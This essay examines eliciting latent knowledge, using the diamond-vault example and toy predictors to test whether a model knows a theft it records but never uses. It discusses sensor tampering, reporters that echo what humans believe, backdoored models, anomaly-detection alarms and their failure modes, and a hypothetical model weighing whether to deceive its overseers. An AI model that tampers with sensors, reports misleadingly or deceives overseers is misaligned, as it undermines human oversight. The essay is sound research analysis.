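# Whether a model knows a fact it represents but does not use

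## What it means to know by explanation, and the unused note of a theft

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained machine-learning model to report what it knows, including things that its overseers cannot check for themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. Anyone who proposes a solution needs some view of what it means for a model to know a fact, because a reporting method that misses a fact has failed only if the model knew it. Under one family of proposals, a model knows a fact when the fact is part of the best explanation of the model's predictions. A difficult case for these proposals is a model that records a fact accurately every time but never uses it.

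### The vault

The standard example is a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and actuators that no human can operate them all, so an AI system does. The core of that system is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. Humans judge which forecasts look good, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure picks the actions with the best-looking forecast.

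Some action sequences produce footage that looks good even though the outcome is bad. The diamond may have been replaced with a fake, or someone may have tampered with the camera. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor intuitively "knows" about the tampering, since it could not otherwise have predicted what a tampered camera would show. Their example is a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables joined by conditional probabilities. If it expects the camera to show a diamond because a robber will interfere with the camera, the interference must appear somewhere in the probabilities it computes.

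They would therefore add a reporter, a second component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers can train the reporter on episodes simple enough for humans to label with confidence. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. One translates the predictor's internal variables into human terms. The other predicts what a human would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer. They agree wherever the human is right but differ in the cases that matter, where the tampering is too clever for a human to notice.

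Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since confirmed a version of this worry by proving that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on the agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. That is a reason to look inside the model, but a trained network contains a great deal of information, and somebody has to decide which of it counts as knowledge. Friedl and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of its environment and note that philosophers have no universally accepted theory of knowledge. They also clarify that "latent" means hidden from whoever is asking the question, so the AI may have either inferred the fact or seen it directly.

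### What the ELK report says about knowledge

Christiano and colleagues take up the word "knowledge" in an appendix, and they "don't pretend to have a formal definition". They give a list of signs instead. Suppose a model answers a question about some real thing Z, and a different answer would have been better. The following features together strongly suggest that the model knew the better answer:

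- The question is unambiguously about Z, in this case and in the training examples.
- The two answers are very different from each other.
- Z has observable effects, and the human roughly understands them.
- The model understands how the human talks about Z, and would answer correctly where the human could estimate Z (if correct answers lowered its loss, the penalty that training minimizes).
- Z matters to the loss: the best output depends on Z.
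- Some feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with Z, and that correlation is causally responsible for a lower loss.
- On the input in question, the model's output earns a much lower loss than it would have earned had the worse answer been the true one, and it does so by virtue of that same feature.

The last three items matter most because they connect something inside the model to how well it performs, so a correlation alone would not satisfy them. According to the appendix, the signs are not necessary conditions, and a critic might even construct a case that shows all of them but in which the model intuitively still does not know. People must make the final judgment until someone solves the problem. The three researchers found this acceptable because every approach then available failed in cases where nobody would seriously dispute that the model knew.

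Paul Christiano, the report's first author, has also given a shorter informal version. He would say that a model knows the value of X only when it behaves differently depending on X, and does so to obtain a lower loss. This version is stricter because it makes such behavior a requirement for knowledge, not just a sign of it. Christiano conceded that this is not well defined either, and he regarded that gap as the main way in which ELK itself lacks a precise definition.

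### Explanation by mechanism

The proposal to define knowledge by explanation grew out of a follow-up post of November 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The post distinguishes two explanations of why a predictor forecasts that a diamond will sit still from one frame to the next. The teleological explanation is that training shaped the predictor to match reality, and in reality diamonds sit still. The mechanistic explanation, which is the kind that matters here, describes why these particular weights, run on this range of inputs, produce this pattern of forecasts, without reference to where the model came from. It should always be available in principle, because the weights "screen off" the training, meaning that once the weights are fixed, the history makes no further difference to what the computation does.

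Two predictors can make the same pattern of forecasts but have different mechanistic explanations for it. A crude predictor might treat objects as basic and assume they keep their properties, while a sophisticated one might simulate photons bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same, but the usual explanation no longer holds, because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. The picture stays the same because the robber noted how the diamond looked and built something that reflects light in the same way. The usual explanation would fail even if the fake were an atom-for-atom replica. Atoms ordinarily stay in place because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, but here the disturbance was enormous and the robber deliberately recreated the arrangement.

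Ramana Kumar, an AI safety researcher who responded to the post in 2022, summarized the implied definition as saying that the predictor knows P if one can explain its outputs mechanistically by starting from P as an assumption in its world model. He meant this as a criticism, pointing out that a counterexample to ARC's approach would need a predictor that forecasts a safe-looking diamond for the usual reason while knowing that the diamond is not safe. If knowing of the danger just means that the usual reason does not apply, no such case can exist, and the approach looks unfalsifiable.

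Christiano answered that one can still look for cases where people would intuitively judge that the model knows of a difference between two mechanisms, but no explanation of its behavior separates them. The underlying claim, as he put it, is that if every small argument that explains the model's behavior on the training set also applies to the new input, the model does not know that anything odd is happening on that input.

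All of this depends on what counts as an "explanation", which nobody has defined precisely. The Alignment Research Center admits that it has no adequate account. Its own candidate is the heuristic argument, which is reasoning that falls short of proof and that new information can overturn. It mentions causal scrubbing, a method from the safety group Redwood Research, as another candidate. This gap is serious for a large network but matters less for a model so small that anyone can see how it works.

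### A predictor with a note that nothing reads

In an invented example, a predictor of that kind receives the first of two frames that a camera takes in each episode, along with a log of the vault's doors. The light in the vault is on in half of the episodes, and when it is off both frames are black. In 10% of episodes, whether the light is on or off, a thief takes the diamond between the frames and leaves a fake that looks exactly like it. The log is enough to work out whether a theft takes place.

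The predictor outputs a copy of the first frame as its forecast of the second. It also uses the door log to compute a number *n*, which is 1 if there is a theft and 0 if there is not. No later step uses *n*.

| Light | Theft | Share of episodes | Value of *n* | Forecast of second frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | No | 45% | 0 | Diamond |
| On | Yes | 5% | 1 | Diamond |
| Off | No | 45% | 0 | Black |
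| Off | Yes | 5% | 1 | Black |

Every forecast is correct. The theft is decodable from *n*, meaning that a separate program can recover it. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal state, can do so with 100% accuracy, while guessing "no theft" every time would score 90%. Ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of the internal state to see whether the outputs change, gives the opposite impression, because setting *n* to 0 in every episode, flipping it, or filling it with random values changes none of the forecasts.

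Half of the forecasts show a diamond and half are black, and the light explains all of that variation. In the Alignment Research Center's notation, *f* is the model together with one chosen property of its output, here 1 if the forecast shows a diamond and 0 if it is black. The average of *f* is 0.5. On a lit night with a theft, *f* is 1, which is 0.5 above the average, and the copying rule explains all of that difference, just as it does on a lit night without a theft. Adding the theft as a premise would not improve the explanation, so the best explanation would leave it out.

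Under the explanation-based definition, this predictor does not know of the theft. Christiano's informal version gives the same result, because the forecast never varies with *n*. Both formulations are later and stricter than the ELK report's list of signs of knowledge. The predictor lacks several of those signs. The note *n* correlates perfectly with the theft, but the correlation does not reduce loss, and the best forecast is the same whether or not a theft occurs. These signs are not necessary conditions, however, so their absence does not establish that the predictor is ignorant.

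The toy case also shows why the definition has to exclude explanation by training history. Copying the last frame scores well in training partly because thieves in this world leave perfect fakes. If the fakes were shoddy, copying would fail in the lit episodes with a theft. A full history of how the predictor came to copy frames would therefore include thefts. But so would the history of a copying predictor without *n*, and we wouldn't say that predictor knows tonight's diamond is a fake.

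This is also very nearly the counterexample Kumar described. The forecast shows a safe-looking diamond, the usual reason for that forecast applies, and something in the model marks the theft with perfect accuracy. It remains an open question whether a mark the model does not use amounts to knowledge, and people who accept what the definition implies here hold that it does not.

### The same forecasts by way of the theft

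A second invented predictor produces exactly the same forecasts by a different route. It keeps a record *r* of whether someone has taken the diamond, and a description *k* of whatever the thief left behind. If *r* is 0, it draws the diamond. If *r* is 1, it draws the object that *k* describes, which on a theft night happens to look just like the diamond. The explanation of its forecast on a lit theft night runs: the diamond left, a fake with the same appearance arrived, the light is on, so the camera will show that appearance. The theft is in the explanation, and on the definition this predictor knows of it. (It is also true of this predictor that its output always matches the last frame. That sentence describes the pattern, though, and does not explain how the weights produce it.)

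Ablation can confirm the difference if *r* is overwritten in both directions. Erasing *k* on theft nights makes the predictor forecast an empty pedestal whenever the light is on, which is wrong in 5% of all episodes. Setting *r* to 0 on a theft night doesn't change the forecast, because the predictor then draws the real diamond and the picture is identical. That test alone would make *r* look as idle as *n*. But setting *r* to 1 on a lit night without a theft does change the forecast, because *k* is then blank and the pedestal comes out empty. No value of *n* changes the copying predictor's forecast.

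The two formulations also differ on the perfect fake. Kumar's sentence covers the second predictor, but Christiano's wording doesn't if "behaves differently" refers only to outputs, because the forecast is the same with or without a theft. To count the second predictor as knowing, Christiano's version has to include the intermediate steps, or what would happen if the predictor's record were wrong. The last sign on the ELK report's list has the same problem with a perfect fake. Kumar's version states the idea better, although it was offered as a complaint.

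The difference also matters in practice, because the Alignment Research Center wants to use explanations to trigger an alarm. In the simplest version, the diamond can appear on camera for several separate reasons, each with its own probability. The developers choose a small number ε, larger than the total probability of bad reasons in the training data. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the diamond's appearances is "plausibly good". The alarm goes off if any plausibly good set fails to account for a new appearance.

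For the second predictor, the diamond appears in 50% of episodes, 45% because it stayed where it was and 5% because a fake took its place. The ordinary reason covers nine-tenths of these appearances, so with ε at 0.1 it is plausibly good by itself. It does not explain the picture on a theft night, so the alarm sounds. (The developers would want thefts to be much rarer than this in real training data.) The copying predictor has a single reason for every diamond it draws, including those on lit theft nights, so the alarm stays silent while *n* is 1.

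### Four ways for information to look idle

An experimenter who erases a unit in a real network and sees no change in the forecasts may have found something like *n*, but at least three other arrangements give the same result.

The note *n* is never read. The predictor's output doesn't depend on it for any input, so we can explain its outputs in every possible episode without mentioning the theft.

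**A model may use a fact only on inputs that were not examined.** The copying predictor could be changed to consult *n* only when there is a red tag on the pedestal, and then to forecast a black frame if *n* is 1. If none of the examined episodes contains a red tag, erasing *n* will not change the predictions on them. Backdoors work this way. The Alignment Research Center describes a model trained to do its ordinary task on a clean dataset and to output large numbers on a special second dataset, with minimal effect on the clean one. An explanation that covers only the model's behavior on the clean data can omit the backdoor, but one that also covers the special inputs must include it.

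The same post puts a pressure plate under the diamond as a second sensor. Suppose that the fake is a few grams too light, and that the predictor uses *n* to forecast the plate's reading but not to forecast the picture. Someone who looks only at the picture forecast will find a copying rule and no theft, but if they also look at the plate forecast, they will find that the theft explains the drop in weight.

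Suppose now that the fake does not glint under the light as the diamond does, and that the predictor keeps two identical notes, *n* and *n′*. It draws the glint only when both are 0. Setting *n* to 0 changes no forecast, because *n′* still records any theft. Setting both to 0 makes the forecast wrong in the 5% of episodes that combine a theft with a lit vault. The theft is therefore part of the explanation of the forecasts under examination, so by the definition the predictor knows of it, and the null result from changing *n* alone was misleading. Setting *n* to 1 on a lit night without a theft would have revealed that the predictor uses the note, because the glint would have vanished from the forecast.

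Duplication is a problem for the experimenter's test, and a better test deals with it. The red tag and the pressure plate raise a different problem. In those cases, the experimenter's finding is right for the forecasts examined but becomes wrong when the range of inputs or outputs grows, even though no weights have changed. "The model does not know of the theft" is therefore incomplete without an explained set, meaning the behaviors (outputs over a range of inputs) that the explanation has to account for. The Alignment Research Center's notation includes this set, since one has to pick a property of the output and a set of inputs before there is anything to explain.

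If the explained set is only the camera picture on untagged nights, then the predictor with the red-tag rule, the predictor with the plate forecast and the plain copying predictor all count as not knowing about the theft. Adding tagged nights to the set changes the result for the first, and adding plate readings changes it for the second. Neither addition changes it for the plain copying predictor, because *n* still has no influence on its outputs. The idea of a mechanistic explanation does not determine which explained set is right, so whoever applies the definition has to choose it on other grounds, such as which failures of the vault they are trying to catch.

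## The view that only information in use is knowledge

On the use view, information counts as knowledge only if the model's behavior depends on it. Nothing the copying predictor does depends on its note *n*, so on this view it does not know of the theft, and a definition that gives this result does not need to be changed. The case for the view starts from a practical worry about how large a reporter would have to be.

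### The cost of an honest reporter

An honest reporter translates the predictor's internal variables into human terms, and Christiano accepts that this may take an arbitrarily large amount of computation. This need not make ELK impractical, because the reporter could still be small relative to the predictor. For example, if a reporter always needs 0.1% as much computation as its predictor, its computation has no upper limit, because predictors can keep growing, but it adds little to the total. ELK would be impractical if the reporter had to be arbitrarily larger than the predictor.

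Whether that can happen depends on what counts as knowledge. If knowledge is only what the predictor uses to get a low loss, Christiano sees some hope for a bound of roughly this form:

reporter's complexity ≤ complexity of the part of the predictor that plays a role in its forecasts + a term that depends only on the human's model of the world

He offered this as a hope, without proof, but one can reconstruct the reasoning. If a forecast depends on a fact, some step in the computation must work out that fact in a form that later steps can use. The predictor has already done that work, and a reporter can repeat it with about the same amount of computation. The reporter must then put the result in terms a human would recognize, and how much computation that takes depends on how complicated the human's picture of the world is. This bound on the reporter's computation would not hold if it also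 had to report facts that the predictor never worked out.

Even if the bound holds, it limits only the computation needed to run a reporter. Finding the right reporter through training could still be very hard.

The argument also supports the use view less than it first seems to. A reporter for *n* is about as simple as a reporter can be, since it only reads one number and answers "theft" if that number is 1. The copying predictor has already interpreted the door log, even though it doesn't use the result. So the argument supports some limit on how much work it may take to read a fact out of a model, but *n* is well within any reasonable limit.

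### Dominoes

Without a limit on what counts as knowledge, the obvious standard is that a model knows whatever an ideal observer could infer from its internal state. More formally, one can take a probability distribution over ways the world might be, condition it on the full record of the model's computation, and count whatever follows as known.

Counting everything that follows from a model's information as knowledge attributes far too much to the model. By this standard, a predictor that records the positions of a row of dominoes would know how they will fall even if it had never simulated a domino, because their positions and the laws of physics determine the outcome. A reporter that had to pass on everything the predictor "knew" would have to run the simulation itself, and it would end up knowing much more than the predictor did.

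In the vault case, likewise, suppose an engineer deletes the step that computes *n*. The predictor still receives the door log, which is enough to work out whether there was a theft, so by the inference standard it still knows of the theft, which few people would accept. On the use view, the predictor does not know of the theft either before or after the deletion.

Attributing too much knowledge to a predictor is a problem mostly because overseers may be unable to build a reporter that meets the resulting demand. They lose nothing if a reporter tells them more than the predictor knew. Somebody who thinks that *n* is knowledge can accept all of this. The copying predictor resembles a model that simulated the dominoes, stored the result and then ignored it. The domino argument refutes the inference standard, but it gives no reason to treat a stored result like one that was never computed.

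### Why explanations should leave out idle conditions

A better argument for the use view comes from the alarm that the Alignment Research Center wants to build. The alarm sounds if some set of reasons accounts for at least 1 − ε of the diamond's appearances in training but fails to account for a new one. If an explanation may include conditions that the computation ignores, someone could explain the forecasts of the copying predictor, which ignores *n*, with the rule "it copies the first frame, on nights when *n* is 0". This rule covers 45 of the 50 percentage points in which a diamond appears, or 90%, so it meets the threshold when ε is 0.1. The alarm then sounds on a theft night because the rule doesn't cover it.

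The freedom that makes this look like a success for the note also allows the rule "it copies the first frame, on every night except this one". This rule also covers nearly all of the training data and fails on the new input. Anyone can write a similar rule for any night, so the alarm would never stop.

The center saw this danger and wrote that choosing part of an explanation has to be like picking terms out of a sum, and that the method breaks if the choice becomes like training a classifier that can cherry-pick cases. A natural safeguard is to require every condition in an explanation to help produce the output, and *n* fails that requirement.

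Explanations could be allowed to mention anything the model computes, on the grounds that a computed value like *n* is less arbitrary than a date. This would bring back most of the false alarms, because a large network computes so many values that some combination of them will single out almost any input. That problem seems to be the best reason to think that the verdict on the note follows from something the definition needs, and not from an accident of its wording. But it is a reason about what makes explanations useful for detecting anomalies, so someone could accept it and still conclude that detecting anomalies and finding out what a model knows are different jobs.

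### Whether anything could count against the definition

Kumar objected that the approach is unfalsifiable, because a predictor that knew of the danger would by definition not be making its forecast for the usual reason.

In the comments beneath the Alignment Research Center's post, Christiano replied in part that the plan can fail in ordinary ways. Researchers may never find a suitable notion of explanation, a way to tell whether an explanation applies to a given input, or an efficient method of finding explanations for a large model. He compared it to a three-step plan whose last step is hard to judge before anyone knows how the first one went.

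He also denied that the link between knowledge and explanation is true by definition, since people can look for a model that, intuitively, knows two mechanisms differ even though no explanation distinguishes them. They can also drop the word "know" and look for a plausible case in which training produces a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with the sensors, but no explanation distinguishes the tampering from the normal reason for a good-looking picture. If someone formalizes explanations, a third test will be to run the method on actual backdoors and tampering and see whether it catches them.

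This answers Kumar only if "knows" has a meaning independent of the definition. Someone who says that knowledge is use, and that no intuition could show otherwise, concedes Kumar's point. The use view is more interesting as a claim about what people mean, or ought to mean, when they say that a model knows something, and the theft note is a fair test of that claim.

Taken literally, the note is not the kind of case Christiano asked for, because he asked for two mechanisms behind one output. His simplest example is a circuit that outputs 1 if either A or B is true. The predictor with the record *r* has this structure. It forecasts a diamond either because *r* is 0 and it draws the original, or because *r* is 1 and it draws a fake that looks the same. Two different things can also happen in the vault with the copying predictor, but a single mechanism produces its forecast in both cases, so there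 is no pair of mechanisms for an explanation to separate.

The note does bear on the broader claim Christiano was defending, that a model doesn't know anything odd is happening on an input if every small explanation of its training behavior also applies there. The copying rule applies on theft nights, so the claim is false if *n* is knowledge of the theft and survives if it is not. Whether the note is a counterexample therefore depends on the judgment people disagree about, and the note cannot settle the dispute. But it does weaken Kumar's charge. For anyone who thinks *n* is knowledge, the copying predictor knows of the danger and still makes its forecast for the usual reason. Those two facts contradict each other only if one has already accepted the definition.

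In the same discussion, Vikrant Varma proposed a case that turns out differently. On every input, a model deliberates about whether to tell the truth or deceive its overseers, and in training it always decides to tell the truth. Its deliberation is therefore part of the explanation of its good behavior. Christiano answered that one can replace the outcome of the deliberation with the constant "tell the truth" and still explain everything the model did in training. On the input where the model decides to lie, the constant no longer explains its output, so the method raises a flag. This works because the decision changes the output on that input. The note never changes an output, so the same answer does not work for *n*.

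### A harder case from number theory

A better candidate for what Christiano asked for would have two mechanisms that both produce the output and that nothing in the model distinguishes. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives the Fermat test, a quick check of whether a number *N* is prime, as the closest known case. *N* passes the test if, for a randomly chosen whole number *a* smaller than *N*, dividing *a*^*N* by *N* leaves a remainder of *a*.

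Every prime passes the Fermat test, and most other numbers fail. With *a* = 2, 15 fails because 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15. But a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16 (each prime factor minus one) happen to divide 560. So a number can pass because it is prime or because of a numerical coincidence, and no step in the test distinguishes the two cases.

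An analogous case is a predictor that forecasts smiling faces on camera both when people are happy and when someone has tampered with the camera, with no internal difference between the two cases. ARC grants that such a predictor in some sense "doesn't know" which has happened and couldn't answer honestly. One might then say that there was no knowledge to elicit.

ARC advises against excusing a failure on the grounds that the model did not know. It argues that while "knowledge" is such a vague concept, this excuse makes it easy to hide every failure in the parts of the concept that nobody understands. This is a difficulty for the claim that nothing needs repair, because ARC proposed defining knowledge by explanation and still does not think "it didn't know" settles a case. The excuse is also weaker for the copying predictor than it would be for the Fermat test, since the predictor has worked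 out exactly which nights have a theft.

Better tests can distinguish the two kinds of number, so the Fermat example is not a real counterexample. One of them, the Rabin–Miller test, uses smaller powers. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67. The square of 67 therefore also leaves a remainder of 1. This shows that 561 is not prime, because when *N* is prime, only the remainders 1 and *N* − 1 have squares that leave a remainder of 1. ARC worries that a learning process could find the Fermat test without finding a test like Rabin–Miller, as mathematicians did for a long time.

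ARC knows of no case in which either of two clearly distinct mechanisms can produce an output and there is no efficient way to tell which one did. It regards this as fairly weak evidence, partly because nobody has said precisely what makes two mechanisms distinct. It guessed there was about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

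### Leaving the borderline cases for later

Christiano carried on without a well-defined version of the use view because he thought the cases where the model obviously knew the answer were enough to work on, as long as every method failed on some of them. Arguments about borderline cases would become necessary once a method handled all the obvious ones, but he suspected that the progress needed to get that far would clear up most of the ambiguity. He added that the ambiguity matters more for people trying to prove ELK impossible, because their arguments very often depend on unclear cases.

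This is sensible advice for someone looking for a method, but it gives the use view little support because it only postpones murky cases like the theft note. Christiano also agreed with a commenter that a solution might follow fairly easily from a good definition of knowledge, which would be a reason to work on the definition sooner.

Whether a model knows information it doesn't use affects what counts as success. Christiano and colleagues require only that a model never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. They call it unambiguously wrong to say that a chair looks the same because it has been there the whole time, when someone has secretly swapped it for an identical one. The theft of the diamond is the same kind of event. But if the copying predictor doesn't know of the theft, its reporter could say every night that the diamond never moved, be wrong on every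 theft night, and still meet the requirement.

### Belief as a pattern in decisions

Some formal definitions of belief do not mention explanation. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors, 2023) gives one as part of a definition of deception. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates this definition of belief as two conditions. An agent believes a proposition φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false.

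Under this definition, an agent cannot believe a fact that its decisions never respond to, because such a fact always fails the requirement that the agent would have acted differently. Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It observes its type, then defends or retreats. An opponent sees that move but not the signaller's type, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for the move that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak.

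The opponent does best to attack only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller then gets 2 points for defending and 1 for retreating, so it defends, and so does a strong one. When a weak signaller defends, the opponent holds back, as it would if it had observed that the signaller was strong. It would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak. The opponent therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

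The signaller has directly observed that it is weak, but it would have defended either way, so by the definition it does not believe that it is weak. (It does not believe that it is strong either, as the paper's definition of deception requires.) If escaping attack were worth half a point instead of 2, a weak signaller would do better to retreat. Its move would then depend on its type, so it would believe that it is weak. Only the payoffs differ between the two versions of the game, and the signaller has observed the same thing in both.

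If we treat a forecast as a decision, the copying predictor doesn't believe that there has been a theft, which is the result defenders of the use view want. But the predictor with the record *r* doesn't believe it either, because a perfect fake leaves its forecast unchanged (Christiano's informal wording has the same problem). A definition based only on decisions is therefore stricter than the explanation-based one, which counts this predictor as knowing. A defender of the use view has to say whether "using" information means that it changes the output or that it helps produce it. The second answer seems better, since the predictor plainly relies on *r*.

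### Belief as a separate model of the world

Friedl and colleagues, including Ward and Everitt, instead use causal influence diagrams, graphs of cause and effect with special nodes for an agent's decisions and for its utility, the score it tries to maximize. One diagram describes the real environment and another describes the environment as the agent takes it to be. The agent's policy, its rule for making decisions, is separate from both diagrams.

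An answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is honest if *y* is the most probable value according to the agent's subjective diagram, given everything the agent observes:

Pr(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | observations), for every possible value *ŷ*

This condition does not require any decision to respond to *Y*. An agent can assign a probability of 1 to a theft and never act on it, so in this framework it can believe a fact it does not use.

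Their account of dishonesty depends on this. An agent might have only one decision to make, its answer, and always say what its evaluator would believe. If a theft is invisible to the evaluator, this agent says that the diamond is safe whether or not there has been a theft. Friedl and colleagues count the agent as dishonest if its subjective diagram makes a theft more likely than not. But under the two conditions in the war game, the agent has no belief that there was a theft, because its answer would have been the same without one. It is then hard to see what the agent could be dishonest about. A defender of the use view can reply that other behavior depends on the theft, such as a forecast of what the camera will show, but the copying predictor has no such behavior.

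Friedl and colleagues connect beliefs to decisions through a theorem from Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. Roughly, the closer an agent comes to choosing the best policy under every possible shift in its environment, the closer its subjective diagram must be to the true one. The theorem covers almost all environments that meet two conditions. The agent's decision must not affect the environment except through its utility, and some shift in the environment must make a previously best policy no longer best.

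In the vault, copying the first frame is the best policy whatever the odds of a theft or of the light being on. If only those odds shift, the best policy does not depend on the environment and the theorem does not apply. If the shifts also include shoddy fakes, the best policy does depend on the environment, but the copying predictor no longer does well under every shift. Either way, the theorem gives no reason to think the copying predictor believes there was a theft.

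It gives no reason to deny it either. Friedl and colleagues assume that the subjective diagram contains the same variables as the real one, so every agent in their framework has some probability for a theft, even one that has never computed anything about thefts. They allow an agent to represent the world explicitly or only implicitly, and they avoid choosing between the view that beliefs are internal representations and the view that they are dispositions to behave. If *n* is part of the copying predictor's subjective diagram, the predictor believes that there was a theft, but the framework has no rule for deciding which parts of a network belong to that diagram.

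## The view that unused information is knowledge too

People often know things that they never act on. On the availability view, models can too, because information counts as knowledge if the model could use it with limited effort. A very small change would make the copying predictor's forecast depend on its note *n*, so on this view the predictor knows of the theft.

The view also fits what overseers want from ELK. Christiano and colleagues introduce latent knowledge as facts that the camera does not show but that would change people's opinion of a predicted future if they learned them. The theft is such a fact, whether or not any forecast depends on it. Suppose a thief permanently blocks the camera with a screen. That is when overseers most need to ask the predictor what is happening behind the screen. But nothing there can affect the picture any more, so on the use view, a predictor that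 forecasts only the picture no longer knows anything about it.

It is harder to explain what "could" means here, and how much cost is too much.

### The ship and the go-karts

In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Alex Flint (2021) looked for a way to tell what a machine knows from its physical state. He would be concerned if his robot vacuum cleaner were building a model of human psychology, whether or not it acted on that model. He also wanted a method that did not involve asking the machine, because it could lie.

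Even so, he tried a definition based on action in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), in which a system gains knowledge as its performance comes to depend on the world being a particular way. In one example, a computer searches the sky for a satellite and has enough power to send it only one message. At first, its chance of success is about the same wherever the satellite is. By the time it is ready to transmit, it will succeed if the satellite is where the computer has calculated and fail otherwise.

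Flint's relocation test measures this dependence. The tester leaves an agent in one environment for a while, then suddenly moves it to another. The tester compares the agent's performance there with how it would have performed had it been there from the start, and repeats this for many similar environments. The further the moved agent systematically falls short, the more it had learned about the first environment.

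Flint applied the test to three go-karts. The first estimates the shape of each turn with a camera and plans ahead. If somebody replaces a right turn with a left turn just as it enters, it drives the left turn badly because it has already partly committed to a right turn. The second drives straight until it hits a wall, corrects its course and carries on, so the swap makes no difference. The third drives like the second but also saves readings from many sensors to a hard drive. Its hard drive holds more information about the track than the first go-kart does, but the swap doesn't change the third go-kart's driving either, so by this test it has learned nothing. Flint thought this was the right result.

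Flint rejected the definition because of an example in which a ship produces an accurate map of a coastline, then sinks before anyone uses the map. No action depends on the map, so the relocation test detects no knowledge. Yet anyone who had gone aboard would have seen an accurate map taking shape, and Flint found it strange to deny that this was knowledge. To answer the objection that the ship could have survived and used the map, he described in a comment a ship unknowingly sailing into a storm that is certain to destroy it. He still thought that this ship gained knowledge and then lost it.

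The copying predictor does no better than the ship. If somebody moves it from a theft night to a night without a theft after it has computed *n*, its forecast stays the same and stays correct. The forecast of the predictor with the record *r* also stays correct after that move, since a perfect fake looks just like the diamond, but moving the predictors to a vault with shoddy fakes shows the difference between them. The predictor with the record would have drawn the shoddy fake correctly if it had been in the second vault from the start, but if it arrives after recording a perfect fake, it draws the wrong object. The copying predictor gets the shoddy fake wrong either way, so the move doesn't make it less accurate. The relocation test therefore agrees with the explanation-based definition about both predictors, and anyone persuaded by the ship has reason to doubt both methods.

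### Why a map might differ from a recording

A commenter on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* pointed out that Flint's argument about the ship applies equally to the third go-kart, so either both contain knowledge or neither does. We could retrieve the go-kart's data recorder and find accurate sensor readings, and it would be strange to deny that these were knowledge just because nobody used them.

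This seems right if the only question is whether anyone used the information. But the commenter noticed that the map and the recording also differ in how much computation someone would need before the information could improve a decision about where to turn. A navigator can more or less read the answer off a map, while a driver would first have to reconstruct the track from raw readings. This difference is a matter of degree, and it exists even if nobody ever opens the map or the recording.

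In these terms, *n* is like the map, and the door log is more like the recording. Flint similarly said he would worry less about an AI that had only recorded videos of people, even if the videos contained all the data needed to model human psychology. He was interested in information that is ready to act on.

A short record can still be hard to use. Flint imagined carving the moon's position into a piece of wood night after night. The carvings would be very simple, but nobody could do as much with them as with a textbook on Newtonian mechanics. Another commenter, Chloe Thompson, proposed measuring the knowledge in a record by how much shorter it makes the shortest program that outputs a given fact. She then noticed that this measure does not account for how long the program takes to run. A short program can try every possible key to a cipher, so by her measure an encrypted record would contain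 nearly as much knowledge as a plain one.

### L-knowledge

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, used an example about books to explain what he thought a definition of knowledge should capture. Suppose you own a book that explains SuperSort, an imaginary sorting algorithm faster than any real one. If somebody asks you to speed up code that includes a sorting step, you can look up SuperSort and try it, so in a practical sense you know how to write it. If your only copy is encrypted, you have to try something else. Both copies hold the same text, and you may not have used either, but only the readable one lets you write SuperSort in a reasonable time.

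For Demski, to know something is for a version of you that is close in computational terms to be able to report it. He offered a provisional definition, which he called L-knowledge. Take a fact X that is either true or false, and a program that reads the predictor's execution trace, meaning the full record of its computation in a given situation. The program outputs two bits. The first is 1 if the program can decide X in this situation, and in that case the second gives the value of X. If *K* is the length of the program and *T* is its running time, the predictor has L-knowledge of X in that situation when such a program exists, its first bit is 1, and

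*K* + log *T* < *L*

A program of 50 bits that runs for 16 steps has a total of 50 + log₂ 16 = 54, which is enough for L-knowledge at any *L* above 54. Doubling the running time increases this total by as much as adding one bit to the program.

The program for the theft note is very short. It finds *n* in the trace, sets its first bit to 1 and copies *n* into the second. If the trace contains a million numbers, pointing to one of them takes about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million, and the remaining instructions are short. If an engineer deletes the step that computes *n*, the program needs its own rules for interpreting the door log, which could easily add hundreds of bits. L-knowledge can therefore distinguish a stored result from something that merely follows from stored data, which the inference standard in the domino argument could not do.

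The first bit lets the program abstain. On some nights the door log may be missing, and then nothing in the trace shows whether there was a theft. If the program had to answer correctly every night, one such night would rule out knowledge on all the others. If it had to answer correctly only on the night in question, knowledge would be far too easy, since either a tiny program that always answers "theft" or one that always answers "no theft" would meet the requirement.

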